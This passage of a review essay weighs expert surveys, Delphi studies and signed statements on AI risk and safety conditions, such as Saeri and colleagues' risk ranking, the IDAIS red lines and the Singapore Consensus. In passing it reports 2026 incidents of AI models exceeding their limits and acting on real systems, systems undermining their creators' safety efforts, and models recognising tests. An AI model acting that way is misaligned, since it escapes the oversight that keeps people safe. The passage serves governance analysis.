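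Letting specialists rate their own specialty is also a problem, because people who spend years on a subject usually believe that it matters and that more money would help. Fifty-two of the 53 respondents found at least one area both important and tractable. O'Brien and colleagues regard this as a strong signal for funders, but it would be stronger if the experts had judged other people's work. The researchers warn that their results are only directional, which is right given the sample size.

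Six of the ten leading areas concern better tests for dangerous capabilities. In 2023, nearly the whole panel wanted labs to run such tests. Less than two years later, researchers said the tests themselves needed improvement. Experts also rated eight areas as important but out of reach with $10 million over two years. These include the security of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and methods for finding information that a model has learned but leaves out of its answers. A small developer can't solve these problems alone.

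### Changes since 2023

None of these later studies put the 50 statements to the same people or to a comparable panel, so the change in opinion can't be measured.

| Study | Panel | What the experts judged |
|---|---|---|
| Schuett and colleagues | 51 experts on AGI safety and governance | What labs should do |
| Uuk and colleagues | 76 experts from five fields | Which measures reduce which risks |
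| O'Brien and colleagues | 53 technical researchers | Where $10 million would help most |
| Romanosky and colleagues | 24 US experts, three rounds | Which laws and policies are desirable and feasible |

The debate has changed since 2023, when it was still worth establishing that experts wanted labs to assess risks at all. In November 2025, the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) reported that the number of companies with a safety framework had more than doubled, but that the overall effectiveness of their measures was uncertain and experts disagreed significantly about whether current approaches were sufficient.

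The idea of an audit has also broadened. In the 2023 survey, audits of a company's governance scored 1.3, compared with 1.8 for audits of its models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes assessing companies' safety and security practices. Its contributors come from more than 20 organisations and include Noemi Dreksler, who also worked on the 2023 survey. They favour auditing, so the proposal can't show how many experts agree. But the reasoning is easy to follow, since a model may be replaced within months of its audit, while a company's practices last longer.

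Doubts about who could do the checking are prominent in the newest survey. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma et al., 2026) surveyed 111 national security practitioners between 30 April and 15 July 2026, 87% of whom had worked for the US government or still did. The Future of Life Institute supported the survey and also helped pay for the first phase of the Millennium Project's study.

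The respondents broadly wanted guardrails but had little confidence that institutions could provide them. They saw slow responses, weak legal frameworks and poor coordination as the largest gaps in defence, ahead of any lack of technology. They also agreed that the government has no dedicated, independent capacity to test AI systems. A government that can't test models itself will find it hard to tell a good auditor from a bad one. When asked whether operators could notice that an AI agent had exceeded its limits, step in and restore safe behaviour, 26% thought it difficult or impossible, and 48% said that it depended entirely on implementation, which the statements of 2023 had left open.

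Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also discuss several incidents from the summer of 2026 in which AI models broke out of the limits set for them and acted against real computer systems. The disclosures they cite date from 21 July or later, after their survey had closed, so they can't have influenced the answers. At least two companies' incidents happened during evaluations. In 2023, four of the five leading statements were about what a lab should do before or after it deploys a model, and none of these would necessarily stop a model from causing harm while its developer is still testing it. Two statements that apply more directly scored below average. The statement that labs should contain models with dangerous capabilities, for example by cutting them off from outside networks, scored 1.3, and the statement that labs should treat internal use of a model with the same care as a public release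 scored 1.0. Experts would probably rate both higher now, but nobody has asked them yet.

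## Which risks do experts rank highest, and whom do they hold responsible?

The surveys of safety practices mostly did not cover which danger developers should deal with first. Between September and November 2025, Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts to compare 24 risks from AI, judge who would suffer from each, and say who should address it. They published the results in June 2026. The experts thought that dangerous AI capabilities and AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks were the most likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030, and they assigned most of the responsibility for addressing the risks to governance bodies and developers of general-purpose AI. The percentages behind this ranking depend heavily on what counts as a catastrophe.

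### The panel and the three rounds

Experts needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial publications on AI governance and risk to qualify. Saeri and colleagues wrote to people in a database they had compiled, asked participants to nominate colleagues, posted a form for volunteers and approached professional networks. They could track responses only for the first two routes, where 163 of the 826 people invited (20%) completed the survey. The researchers acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than experts in general.

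The panel came from 37 countries, but 79% of those whose region is known were from North America or Europe, and only two people were from Africa. Of the 227 whose type of employer is known, 102 worked at universities. Only 12 worked in government and nine at companies building the most advanced AI, the two groups the panel held most responsible.

Except on one question about their top concerns, experts rated only the risks they claimed to know about, between eight and nine each on average. 163 claimed expertise in the lack of transparency of AI systems, and 34 in environmental harm. The 24 results therefore come from 24 overlapping groups of experts, and each group may be unusually alarmed about its own subject.

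In the first round, experts gave ratings and could add reasons. Later they saw histograms of the group's answers and each other's anonymised comments, and could revise their ratings. A language model summarised the comments, with the originals underneath so that experts could check the summary. The supplement describes feedback on vulnerability in the second and third rounds but on severity only in the third, so experts may have had just one chance to reconsider their probabilities.

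In total, 214 experts (79%) completed all three rounds. Saeri and colleagues do not compare the ratings of the 58 who left with those of the experts who stayed. They also do not report how much ratings changed between rounds, although they have published their data. The comments show only that some experts changed their ratings. One raised the vulnerability of schools and universities to interacting AI agents from minimal to high after reading the others' arguments. Another kept rating governments as minimally responsible for addressing fraud, although the majority disagreed. The questionnaire was pre-filled with each expert's earlier answers, which saved time but also made it easy to keep them without reconsidering.

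### Five levels of harm

The researchers defined five levels of severity for ten kinds of harm, so that one scale could cover a cyberattack, a lost election and a polluted river. Three of the ten kinds appear here.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Minor violations at most |
| 2. Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
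| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

For each risk, experts divided 100 points among the five levels. According to MIT FutureTech, the research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology where several of the researchers work, the question was how likely each level of harm was to occur over the next five years. The expected severity is then

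S = 1p₁ + 2p₂ + 3p₃ + 4p₄ + 5p₅

where p₁ is the probability of negligible harm, p₂ that of minor harm, and so on. In an example from MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, probabilities of 20, 30, 30, 15 and 5% give a severity of 2.55.

A risk can score high without having a high chance of catastrophe. For example, a risk with a 50% chance of substantial harm, 45% of severe harm and 5% of catastrophic harm would score 3.55. A risk with a 40% chance of minor harm, 40% of substantial harm and 20% of catastrophic harm would score 3.0, although it is four times as likely to end in catastrophe. Somebody planning for ordinary losses might reasonably worry more about the first risk, and somebody planning for disasters about the second.

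The form also treated the levels as alternatives, but AI-assisted fraud can cause thousands of minor losses and one enormous one in the same year. Some experts seem to have given points to the worst or total harm they expected. One put almost no points on the two lowest levels for disinformation because they believed it had already caused deaths in Ukraine and Russia. Another, rating the loss of human autonomy, described "frequent minor harms, with occasional substantial/severe cases", as if the points represented a mix of incidents. Averaging these answers combines two different quantities.

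### Business as usual and pragmatic mitigations

Experts rated severity under two scenarios. In one, business as usual, organisations and governments keep their current safeguards but add no new ones specific to AI.

In the second scenario, they "make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to address risks from AI". The scenario doesn't specify any measures, a budget, a treaty or whether anyone enforces the efforts. Saeri and colleagues kept it short because a figure such as a share of national income might have anchored the experts' answers without meaning much to them. They accept that the experts may have imagined different policies.

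The comments suggest that the experts had different measures in mind. One assumed controls on computing power and compulsory tests before deployment. Another thought that pragmatic measures would target safety rather than market power, so they would do little about concentration. A third objected to the term "cost-effective", because the nuclear industry does not economise on safety. The panel's lower average in one scenario therefore does not correspond to any particular package of laws that a government could pass.

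### The most severe risks

These are the five risks with the highest expected severity under business as usual. The last two columns give the average probability of catastrophic harm within five years.

| Risk | Severity | Business as usual (95% interval) | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
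| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 5 to 10% |

"Competitive dynamics" means a race between developers or states that leads them to release unsafe systems. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people who deliberately use AI to do harm. "Dangerous capabilities" covers what a system can do, whether the harm comes from misuse, the system's own goals or an accident. The last two categories overlap, since an AI that helps a terrorist make a pathogen belongs in both.

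The order within the table means very little because the severity scores differ by at most 0.05 and the intervals overlap. False information is on the list because experts expected it to cause a lot of moderate harm. AI that pursues goals in conflict with human ones is not on the list, although the panel gave it about a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe.

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had an average probability of catastrophe of at least 10%. With pragmatic mitigations, five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralisation. All 24 remained at 5% or more. Saeri and colleagues use 10% only as a reference line for comparing risks, and small changes to the scale could move a risk across it. The interval for false information also extends below 10%, so the count of 18 is uncertain.

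Expected severity fell for every risk in the second scenario, by between 0.36 and 0.53 points. A decrease is unsurprising, since few people would say that sensible precautions make things worse. Its size may partly reflect a habit of choosing round numbers. One expert noticed that the group's estimates seemed to drop by about five points, and wondered how much of this came from that preference.

Every expert could also pick up to three top concerns from the whole list. Weapons and cyberattacks led, chosen by 26.8% of them, followed by power centralisation at 23.5% and large-scale disinformation and surveillance at 22.1%. The leading figure is about twice the 12.5% each risk would have got if everyone had picked three at random. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among the concerns but only 20th by severity, perhaps because experts outside that field worry about it more than specialists do,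 or because the severity scale doesn't capture everything that worries them.

### A million deaths or $100 billion

The 21.5% for dangerous capabilities is an average of the experts' personal beliefs, and each expert also had to decide what would count as a catastrophe. Either the deaths or the financial loss was enough to qualify. Taken literally, the scale treats a million deaths as no worse than a loss of $100 billion, or $100,000 per death.

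Whether harm is measured in deaths or economic losses matters a lot for some risks. One expert pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 a year lost their jobs for a year, the loss would reach the catastrophic level without any deaths, even in a society that was otherwise flourishing. The choice hardly matters for a risk like an engineered pandemic, because one that killed a million people would probably cost more than $100 billion as well.

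Suppose 100 experts all think there is a 5% chance that cybercrime kills a million people and a 90% chance that it causes total losses of more than $100 billion over five years. Eighty-five of them read the scale in terms of deaths and answer 5%, while 15 read it in terms of money and answer 90%. The average is 0.85 × 5% + 0.15 × 90%, or about 18%. It would be 5% if they had all thought of deaths and 90% if they had all thought of money. The experts differ only in how they read the scale, but their answers make them seem divided about the danger.

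At least some panel members did add up the money. In comments on fraud and cyberattacks, they cited a catastrophic level of $20 billion a year ($100 billion over five years) and claimed that losses already exceed it. An expert who thinks this way will give catastrophic harm a very high probability without expecting anything unusual to happen. Another expert asked whether to count all harm in which AI is involved or only harm that would not have occurred without it, which the scale does not specify. For example, a biased medical formula may deprive some patients of a kidney transplant, but the old method might have failed them too.

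In a trial with six experts, the catastrophic level began at a financial loss of $10 billion, which some risks already exceed in a single year. The researchers then raised the threshold to $100 billion but left the top of the level below at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion falls in neither level. At least one panel member asked where to put such a loss.

Estimates can also vary widely with the number of deaths used to define a catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with stricter definitions, such as 800 million deaths, produced probabilities between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. They describe their own results as broadly consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", a loose standard that would count 2% and 20% as consistent. They also warn that specialists tend to give higher probabilities of extreme events than practised forecasters do.

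The 18 figures cannot be combined into an overall chance of catastrophe, because that depends on how the risks are related. If each of 18 risks had a 10% probability, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸) if the risks were independent, but only 10% if they all described the same event. The panel did not estimate this chance, and Saeri and colleagues warn against reading the results as if it had. The trade magazine IDM came close to doing so in *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, which reported that the panel had found "a very real risk" of an international catastrophe within five years.

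MIT Sloan, the business school at the same university, announced that the catastrophic risks were far above standard tolerability thresholds. For this comparison, the paper cites guidelines from two US agencies that manage dams. The averages do not distinguish a 10% chance of a million deaths in five years from a 10% chance that losses from fraud add up to $100 billion worldwide. The first would be intolerable under almost any rule, but the second might not be, because societies already put up with large losses from ordinary fraud.

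### The most vulnerable and the most responsible

The experts rated seven kinds of actor from 1 to 5 on their vulnerability to each risk (how exposed and sensitive they were to it) and their responsibility for addressing it. They gave the highest vulnerability ratings to AI users and affected stakeholders (people subject to an AI's decisions, such as a loan applicant whom a bank's system rejects), with medians of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk. They gave the highest responsibility ratings to governance actors (governments, regulators and standards bodies) and developers of general-purpose AI, with medians of 4 or 5 for most risks. Affected stakeholders usually got a 2 or 3 for responsibility. Companies that supply computing power and data got some of the lowest vulnerability ratings and comparatively low responsibility ratings.

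Saeri and colleagues consider it normal for one group to bear the harm and another to have to prevent it. Airline passengers, for example, are the most vulnerable to a plane crash, and manufacturers and regulators have to prevent one. But in aviation, binding standards and liability give the responsible parties a reason to act. For AI, such rules are new or missing, and a developer that slows down to make a model safer bears the burden alone while everyone benefits. The panel did not rate this argument, which is the researchers' own, but several experts made similar points in their comments.

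Experts agreed most at the ends of the scale. They reached consensus on 81% of the actor-risk pairs with a median rating of "extremely vulnerable" (5) but on only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable" (3). Part of this difference may come from the consensus rule, which, as the supplement states it, requires a majority of ratings to equal the median. When the median is 5, more than half the ratings must be 5, so those pairs always meet this requirement, while pairs with a median of 3 may not.

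Experts disagreed about how much responsibility developers bear, which the average ratings do not show. One compared general-purpose AI to a knife, which a manufacturer can make harmless only by making it useless, and wanted to hold users responsible. Others blamed deployers, the organisations that build AI into their products, because they decide what data to collect, how long to keep it and who has access. One of them pointed out that the largest developers are also deployers, so a rating for "developers" may partly reflect what these companies do when they sell a service. The expert who gave governments a low responsibility rating for fraud argued that a government's role is to make others deal with the problem, and compared it to a judge, who is not responsible for the crimes that come to court.

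The panel also rated 14 sectors of the economy and found information, finance and national security the most vulnerable. Some organisations are more vulnerable than the rating for their broad sector suggests. The researchers grouped charities and religious organisations with hotels and restaurants, in a sector that got low ratings. Two experts objected, and one cited a 2022 cyberattack that exposed the International Committee of the Red Cross's data on more than 515,000 vulnerable people.

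Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study. According to Saeri and colleagues, the bank reviewed the design but had no influence on the collection, analysis or reporting of the data. Two of the paper's 188 listed authors work at the bank. Many of the authors were panel members, and only the core team of five ran the study. Two people could not have raised finance's ranking much, but a bank has an interest in which sectors researchers ask about.

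### AI welfare

One of the 24 risks was the mistreatment of AI systems that might be able to suffer. None of the ten kinds of harm on the scale covered AI systems, so the researchers told experts to adapt the column for human and civil rights. The seven actors didn't include AI systems either. Some experts rated harm to AI, and others rated harm to people who wrongly believe an AI has feelings.

A five-point scale is poorly suited to rating AI welfare. One expert was more than 99.999% sure that there was nothing to worry about, but thought that in the remaining cases the suffering could be many orders of magnitude worse than all factory farming. On the form, that becomes a tiny probability of level 5, the same level as a $100 billion loss. Saeri and colleagues leave AI welfare out of their main figures and say that its low ratings do not mean the experts thought it unimportant. They still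 include it in the "all 24 risks" with at least a 5% chance of catastrophe, though that 5% is very hard to interpret for AI welfare.

### From a ranking of risks to conditions

Schuett and colleagues' survey covered 50 practices for AI developers, most of which respondents strongly endorsed. The risk ranking is a reason to start with the practices aimed at dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks: testing whether a model can help design a pathogen or break into a network, containing the model if it can, and limiting who may use it. The experts who ranked the risks also hold developers of general-purpose AI responsible for this work, because a company that buys access to a finished model acts too late, or on too small a scale, to prevent the worst harms.

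The panel thought the risks of power centralisation, inequality and environmental harm would stay above 10% even with mitigations, yet none of the five leading practices from 2023 does much about them. A developer can test its model perfectly and still put many people out of work or gain too much power. Saeri and colleagues suggest competition policy and labour protections, which only governments can provide. AI safety specialists could easily leave these measures out of a list of conditions.

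The list mixes harms with their causes, so the order of the risks is not the order in which to act. A race between developers, for example, makes several other entries more likely. With mitigations, the panel's estimate for competitive dynamics fell by more than half, from 16.6% to 7%, while its estimates for dangerous capabilities and weapons fell by less than half. Slowing the race might therefore be a better first step than its place in the table suggests. One expert proposed that developers set up a jointly owned mutual insurance company and use it to set minimum standards and police one another. This proposal is concrete enough to include in a list of conditions, but the panel never rated it.

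The study also did not rate any other measure, its cost or its side effects. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a web page about the study, says that experts "point to" stronger controls, enforceable rules and international coordination. The researchers drew these conclusions from the ratings. The conclusions are sensible, but an expert could have given every rating that supports them and still opposed a particular law.

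Even without the probabilities, the answers on responsibility can help assess existing proposals. For example, the Millennium Project recommended that users keep a log of what they do with an AGI. Saeri and colleagues' panel saw users as among the people most exposed to AI risks and assigned much more of the responsibility to developers, which is a reason to have the developer keep the log.

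## What do experts agree on when they draft a statement together?

Surveys and Delphi studies collect each expert's answers separately. In a drafting meeting, named people negotiate a text and usually sign it to show they agree. A survey respondent can reject one item and approve the rest, but a signatory has to accept the whole text. But people at a meeting can also rewrite a sentence until they can accept it, which respondents to a one-time survey can't do.

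### The Asilomar AI Principles

In January 2017, the Future of Life Institute held a conference at Asilomar, California, to find out what vision for AI its participants shared. The Institute chose the participants, since its AI conferences are invitation-only, according to its *Asilomar AI Principles*. They included engineers, physicists, economists, philosophers and legal scholars. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who took part, said in a Gizmodo report that the hope was to involve very different groups but ground the process in the knowledge of people who build AI.

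The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the Asilomar AI Principles were drafted. Before the conference, the organisers collected opinions from published reports on how to manage AI and condensed them into draft principles. They surveyed the participants for corrections and additions, and revised the list significantly. At the conference, small groups discussed the principles, added new ones and in several cases wrote competing versions of the same one. The organisers then surveyed everyone on each version. The final list has 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of participants.

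Apart from the group discussions, this is close to a Delphi study. The 90% threshold is also higher than the 75% typical of Delphi studies in medicine. But it applied to each principle separately, so it doesn't show that anyone supported the whole list. With 100 voters, each principle could have had ten opponents, for a total of 230 objections, enough for every participant to have opposed at least two principles. The same few people probably made many of the objections.

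A principle can also win support because people read it differently. One of the 23 is to avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI, because there is no consensus on them. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, signed the principles and agreed with this one, but it bothered him because he thought it implied that superhuman AI was an immediate danger. He was much more worried about job losses and terrorists using AI. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville took the same sentence as a reason to assume that AI will become as capable as possible. The Institute published both comments beside the principle on its website, but people who read only the principles won't see the disagreement.

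More than 5,700 people have signed the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), though most of them saw only the finished list. California's legislature supported the principles in a resolution in 2018, and the California Legislature's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023) reprints them. Such a resolution is a weak form of adoption because it expresses an opinion and doesn't require developers to do anything. Still, a drafted text has the advantage that legislators can copy it word for word, which they could hardly do with a table of ratings.

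### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together senior scientists and governance experts, mainly from China and Western countries. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang started the series in October 2023, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). Participants have since signed statements near Oxford and in Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London.

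In Beijing in March 2024, they agreed on red lines, limits that no AI system should cross. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five, and describes the list as incomplete. No AI system should:

- be able to copy or improve itself unless people expressly approve and help
- act to increase its power and influence unduly
- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction
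- be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm
- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines.

The signatories wanted governments to register AI models and training runs above certain thresholds, and developers to demonstrate that their systems will not cross the lines. They also wanted developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. A country would get access to global markets only if an international audit found that its rules met a common standard. This partly answers the Millennium Project panelists who doubted that the UN could enforce anything, because other countries can restrict trade without sending in inspectors or soldiers. Losing access would matter less to a country with a very large domestic market.

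Some of the wording is vague, which probably made the statement easier to agree on but harder to audit. An auditor can check whether a system copied itself without permission, but not whether it increased its power "unduly" until somebody defines the word. The signatories recognised this problem and asked for methods to make the lines testable before there was a serious risk of crossing them.

At the Venice meeting in September 2024, participants turned to enforcement. IT-Online's *Scientists call for global AI action to avert catastrophe* (2024) reports that they wanted national authorities to require a safety case, a reasoned argument backed by evidence, before a developer deploys a model above a set level of capability. Independent auditors would examine the safety case, and monitoring would continue after release. In July 2025, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists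 from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, the Shanghai participants stated that some AI systems had already shown both the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' safety efforts. They called again for red lines, this time with an international body to coordinate verification.

The latest statement, from London in April 2026, concerns people who misuse AI for cyberattacks and biological weapons, and does not mention red lines. Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) gives the full text in English and in an official Chinese translation. The signatories want governments and developers to agree on levels of cyber capability that trigger tests and a delayed release. They think voluntary promises are not enough, so they want these levels set in a legal compact. For biology, they want compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and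 similar material, and access to the most dangerous capabilities limited to vetted users.

The signatories' position on cyberattacks changed considerably. In 2024 they wanted no AI system to be able to carry out a seriously damaging attack on its own. By 2026 they thought that some systems could carry out offensive operations that used to take specialists weeks, and they asked developers to give trusted defenders early access to fix weaknesses first. This advice is practical if the capability already exists, but it is a way to manage a danger that the 2024 statement was meant to prevent.

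The London statement also predicts that by about April 2027, people with minimal resources will have access to "certain state-level cyberattack capabilities". It gives no probability, and "certain" leaves unclear which capabilities would count. Saeri and colleagues' forecasts are also hard to score, but they at least show how far the experts differed.

Even a signed statement may differ between languages. The English version puts "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" at stake, while the Chinese version has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. Both figures differ by roughly a factor of ten, which looks like a translation error and doesn't affect the recommendations.

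### The Singapore Consensus

Singapore invited scientists to agree on research priorities rather than rules. More than 100 people from 11 countries met there on 26 April 2025, including staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Chinese universities and government AI safety institutes. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Tegmark, Mindermann et al., 2025) began as a draft that a committee of eight academics prepared from the International AI Safety Report and existing research agendas. All participants received the draft, and the organisers revised it over several rounds of written and spoken comments.

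Participants did not have to sign the document. It lists them as contributors in their individual capacities, so those listed took part but may not accept every sentence. The organisers aimed for "points of broad consensus" and did not report a vote.

They asked for research in three areas:

1. Risk assessment, such as better tests and secure facilities where outside auditors can examine a model without being able to steal it.
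2. Development, which means specifying what a system should do, building it and verifying that it meets the specification.
3. Control, which means monitoring a system after release and intervening when it misbehaves.

Tegmark and colleagues also tried to identify work that competitors would gain from sharing. They compare it to aviation, where Boeing and Airbus compete for customers but cooperate on safety information. One of their examples for AI is agreed thresholds for unacceptable risk.

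Agreement was easier because the text excludes policy research. An American company and a Chinese university can both want better tests without agreeing on who should have to run them. The organisers also avoided a dispute over definitions by stating only how they use each term. They use "superintelligence" to mean AI that does any cognitive work far better than people, which, unlike the Millennium Project's definition, allows for it to be under human control.

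The group met again on 18 and 19 May 2026, with over 100 contributors from 13 countries. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) adds a fourth area, societal resilience, because growing misuse has shown that prevention alone is not enough. It also gives more attention to models that recognise when they are being tested and to developers who use AI to oversee other AI. A companion report sets out ten principles for AI agents. For example, "least privilege" means that an agent gets only the access it needs for its task, and "interruptibility" means that people can stop it.

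Casper and Mindermann write that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better methods will not be enough unless developers have stronger incentives to use them. This limits what a technical research agenda can achieve. Incentives are a matter of policy, and the participants were not asked to agree on policy.

### Dissent and status

Experts who draft a statement at a meeting produce wording that decision-makers can use. Researchers who run an anonymous study have to turn its ratings into recommendations themselves, and the Millennium Project's recommendations included items that its panel had rated poorly. Signing a statement also commits experts publicly. Zhang Peng, the head of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, signed the Beijing red lines, so anyone can ask him whether his company respects them. The lab employees in Schuett and colleagues' survey can't be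 questioned this way because their answers are anonymous.

A signed statement does not show who disagreed with it. In October 2026, about 400 scientists signed an open letter calling for an international body to set containment standards for AI that can carry out cyberattacks. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports that Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award (the best-known prize in computer science) with two of the signatories, did not sign. He has argued that the recent incidents were mainly engineering failures. Readers could not tell from the signatures alone whether he had refused, missed the invitation or never received one.

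The most respected people in the room may also have too much influence. In Shanghai, a doctoral student signed the same statement as three Turing Award winners. The student may have fully agreed with it, but would have had to raise any objection in front of them. Staff of the organising body signed too, and they had an interest in ending the meeting with an agreed text.

The organisers have handled these problems differently. At Asilomar, the final survey let people vote against a principle without arguing about it in a group. In Singapore, participants could object in writing, and the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes itself as a "living document" still open to comments. Neither group published the objections that failed. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the organisers'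 account of the Beijing meeting, reports that discussion led to a consensus statement on the first day but doesn't mention how participants settled their disagreements.

In April 2026, another Asilomar meeting, on AI in nuclear and biological security, handled this problem more candidly. More than 100 experts discussed the subject, but *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026) states at the outset that only the conference secretariat adopted the text. This indicates less support than a list of signatures would, but it avoids attributing opinions to people who may not hold them.

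Organizers could test how much the setting matters by having participants rate each sentence anonymously before the negotiation and again after signing. If support rose only among junior participants, for instance, status would be a likely reason.

### Conditions in meetings and anonymous studies

| Condition | Drafting meetings | Anonymous studies |
|---|---|---|
| Test for dangerous capabilities before release | Beijing, Shanghai and London; a research topic in Singapore | 98% agreed (Schuett and colleagues) |
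| Developers must show that a system is safe | Beijing, Venice, Shanghai | 57% gave it a 9 or 10 (Millennium Project) |
| Independent audits | Venice; a research topic in Singapore | 98% agreed (Schuett and colleagues) |
| Report incidents or share threat information | Venice, London, Singapore 2026 | Among the three leading measures (Uuk and colleagues) |
| International institutions | Beijing, Venice, Shanghai | 47% thought a UN AGI agency would be effective (Millennium Project) |
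| No self-copying without human control | Beijing | 41% gave a similar item a 9 or 10 (Millennium Project) |
| People can stop the system | Singapore 2026, for AI agents | 75% gave a protected off-switch a 9 or 10 (Millennium Project) |

Calls to fund safety research are even more widespread. The Asilomar participants wanted this funding to accompany investment in AI, the Beijing signatories gave a figure for it, and participants in Venice and London asked governments to support such research. Supporting it is also the purpose of the Singapore Consensus. The researchers at these meetings would benefit from the funding, so their agreement is less surprising, though that doesn't make them wrong.

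The repetition is also weaker evidence than it looks, because many of the same people attended. Six of the eight academics who drafted the 2025 Singapore text had already signed an IDAIS statement. Support for testing, audits and incident reporting is more convincing because it also appears in surveys, where respondents had no shared text to defend. However, those surveys drew their respondents from the same fairly small field.

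The self-copying rule shows how much the method can affect apparent support. Everyone on the Beijing list signed it, but only 41% of the Millennium Project's raters gave a similar item a 9 or 10. The panels and wording differed. Signatories also accept a condition as part of a package without indicating how highly they value it, so someone who would rate the rule 7 might still sign a statement containing it.

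The Beijing and London statements both omit two of the Millennium Project's highest-rated conditions: that an AGI must identify itself as AI, and that it must not manipulate people psychologically. The Beijing statement's line on deception protects designers and regulators, but not ordinary users. The 2026 Singapore text comes closer, but it treats watermarks and chatbots that reinforce users' harmful beliefs as research topics and doesn't set rules for an AI's conduct.

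The Beijing red line on power also leaves out a danger that Saeri and colleagues' panel ranked among the most severe. It forbids an AI system from seeking undue power for itself, but doesn't forbid a company or government from using an obedient AI to gain control over everyone else. A rule against that would have been harder to present to the officials and chief executives whom the signatories met the next day.

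## How far can expert answers be trusted?

A legislator can learn something about the world from agreement among experts, signed or anonymous, only if experts tend to be right about the question. Researchers can check this for forecasts and factual estimates. Experts' forecasting record is at best indirect evidence of whether their value judgements are right.

### Delphi groups, meetings and plain averages

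*Expert Opinions in Forecasting* (Rowe and Wright, 2001) reviews experiments that compared the accuracy of Delphi groups with that of other groups. Delphi groups were more accurate than ordinary meetings in five studies and less accurate in one. Two studies found no difference, and in another the result depended on the task. In 1968, RAND tested the effect of discussion on students answering about 350 general-knowledge questions. Talking face to face made a group's estimate less accurate more often than not.

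In plain averaging, people answer once without seeing anyone else's answer, and the researcher takes the mean or median. This is a harder test for Delphi because averaging already cancels many individual errors. Rowe and Wright found 16 studies that compared Delphi with this kind of average or with the average of the panel's own first round.

| Result for Delphi against averaging | Studies |
|---|---|
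| Significantly more accurate | 5 |
| More accurate on most items, or not significantly so | 5 |
| More accurate under some conditions only | 2 |
| No substantial difference | 2 |
| Less accurate | 2 |

Rowe and Wright count 12 studies in which Delphi did better than averaging, two in which it did worse, and two ties. But seven of the 12 are only partial successes, and two of the five clear ones may report the same data. The review also doesn't give the size of the gains, so it supports the claim that Delphi is somewhat better than averaging, but not any claim about how much better.

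Two studies relevant to AI panels found that repeated rounds improved accuracy only on some questions. In one, accuracy improved for questions about when an event would happen but not for questions about whether it would, and many of the questions in AI studies are of the second kind. In the other, computing staff and naval personnel became more accurate on questions in their own field and less accurate on questions outside it. The Millennium Project asked lawyers, diplomats and futurists to rate technical properties of AGI, so another round of feedback could have made their answers on those items worse.

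Most of the Delphi experiments used students, general-knowledge questions and simplified feedback. Rowe and Wright suspect that the results therefore understate how well Delphi can work with real experts. They may be right, but these experiments can't confirm it.

### Sackman's critique

The harshest criticism of Delphi came from within RAND, where the method was developed. In *Delphi Assessment*, Sackman (1974) argued that a panel can converge without its members learning anything from one another. In his view, showing members the median in effect tells them the "correct" answer, and anyone who holds out faces another tedious round with the same questionnaire.

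Sackman compared this with an experiment that Muzafer Sherif published in 1936. People sat in a dark room and watched a fixed point of light, which seems to drift because the eye has nothing to compare it with. Alone, they gave very different estimates of how far it moved. Once they heard each other's estimates, their answers converged within about three sessions, although the light had never moved.

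He also cited a study in which people predicted the membership of the US Communist Party in 1936. Without any information, the middle half of their answers ranged from 100,000 to 1,000,000. When the same people received past figures that were five times too high, that range narrowed to 160,000–180,000. For another group, which received the correct figures, the range was 33,000–38,000. Relative to the size of their estimates, the misinformed group agreed slightly more closely than the informed one.

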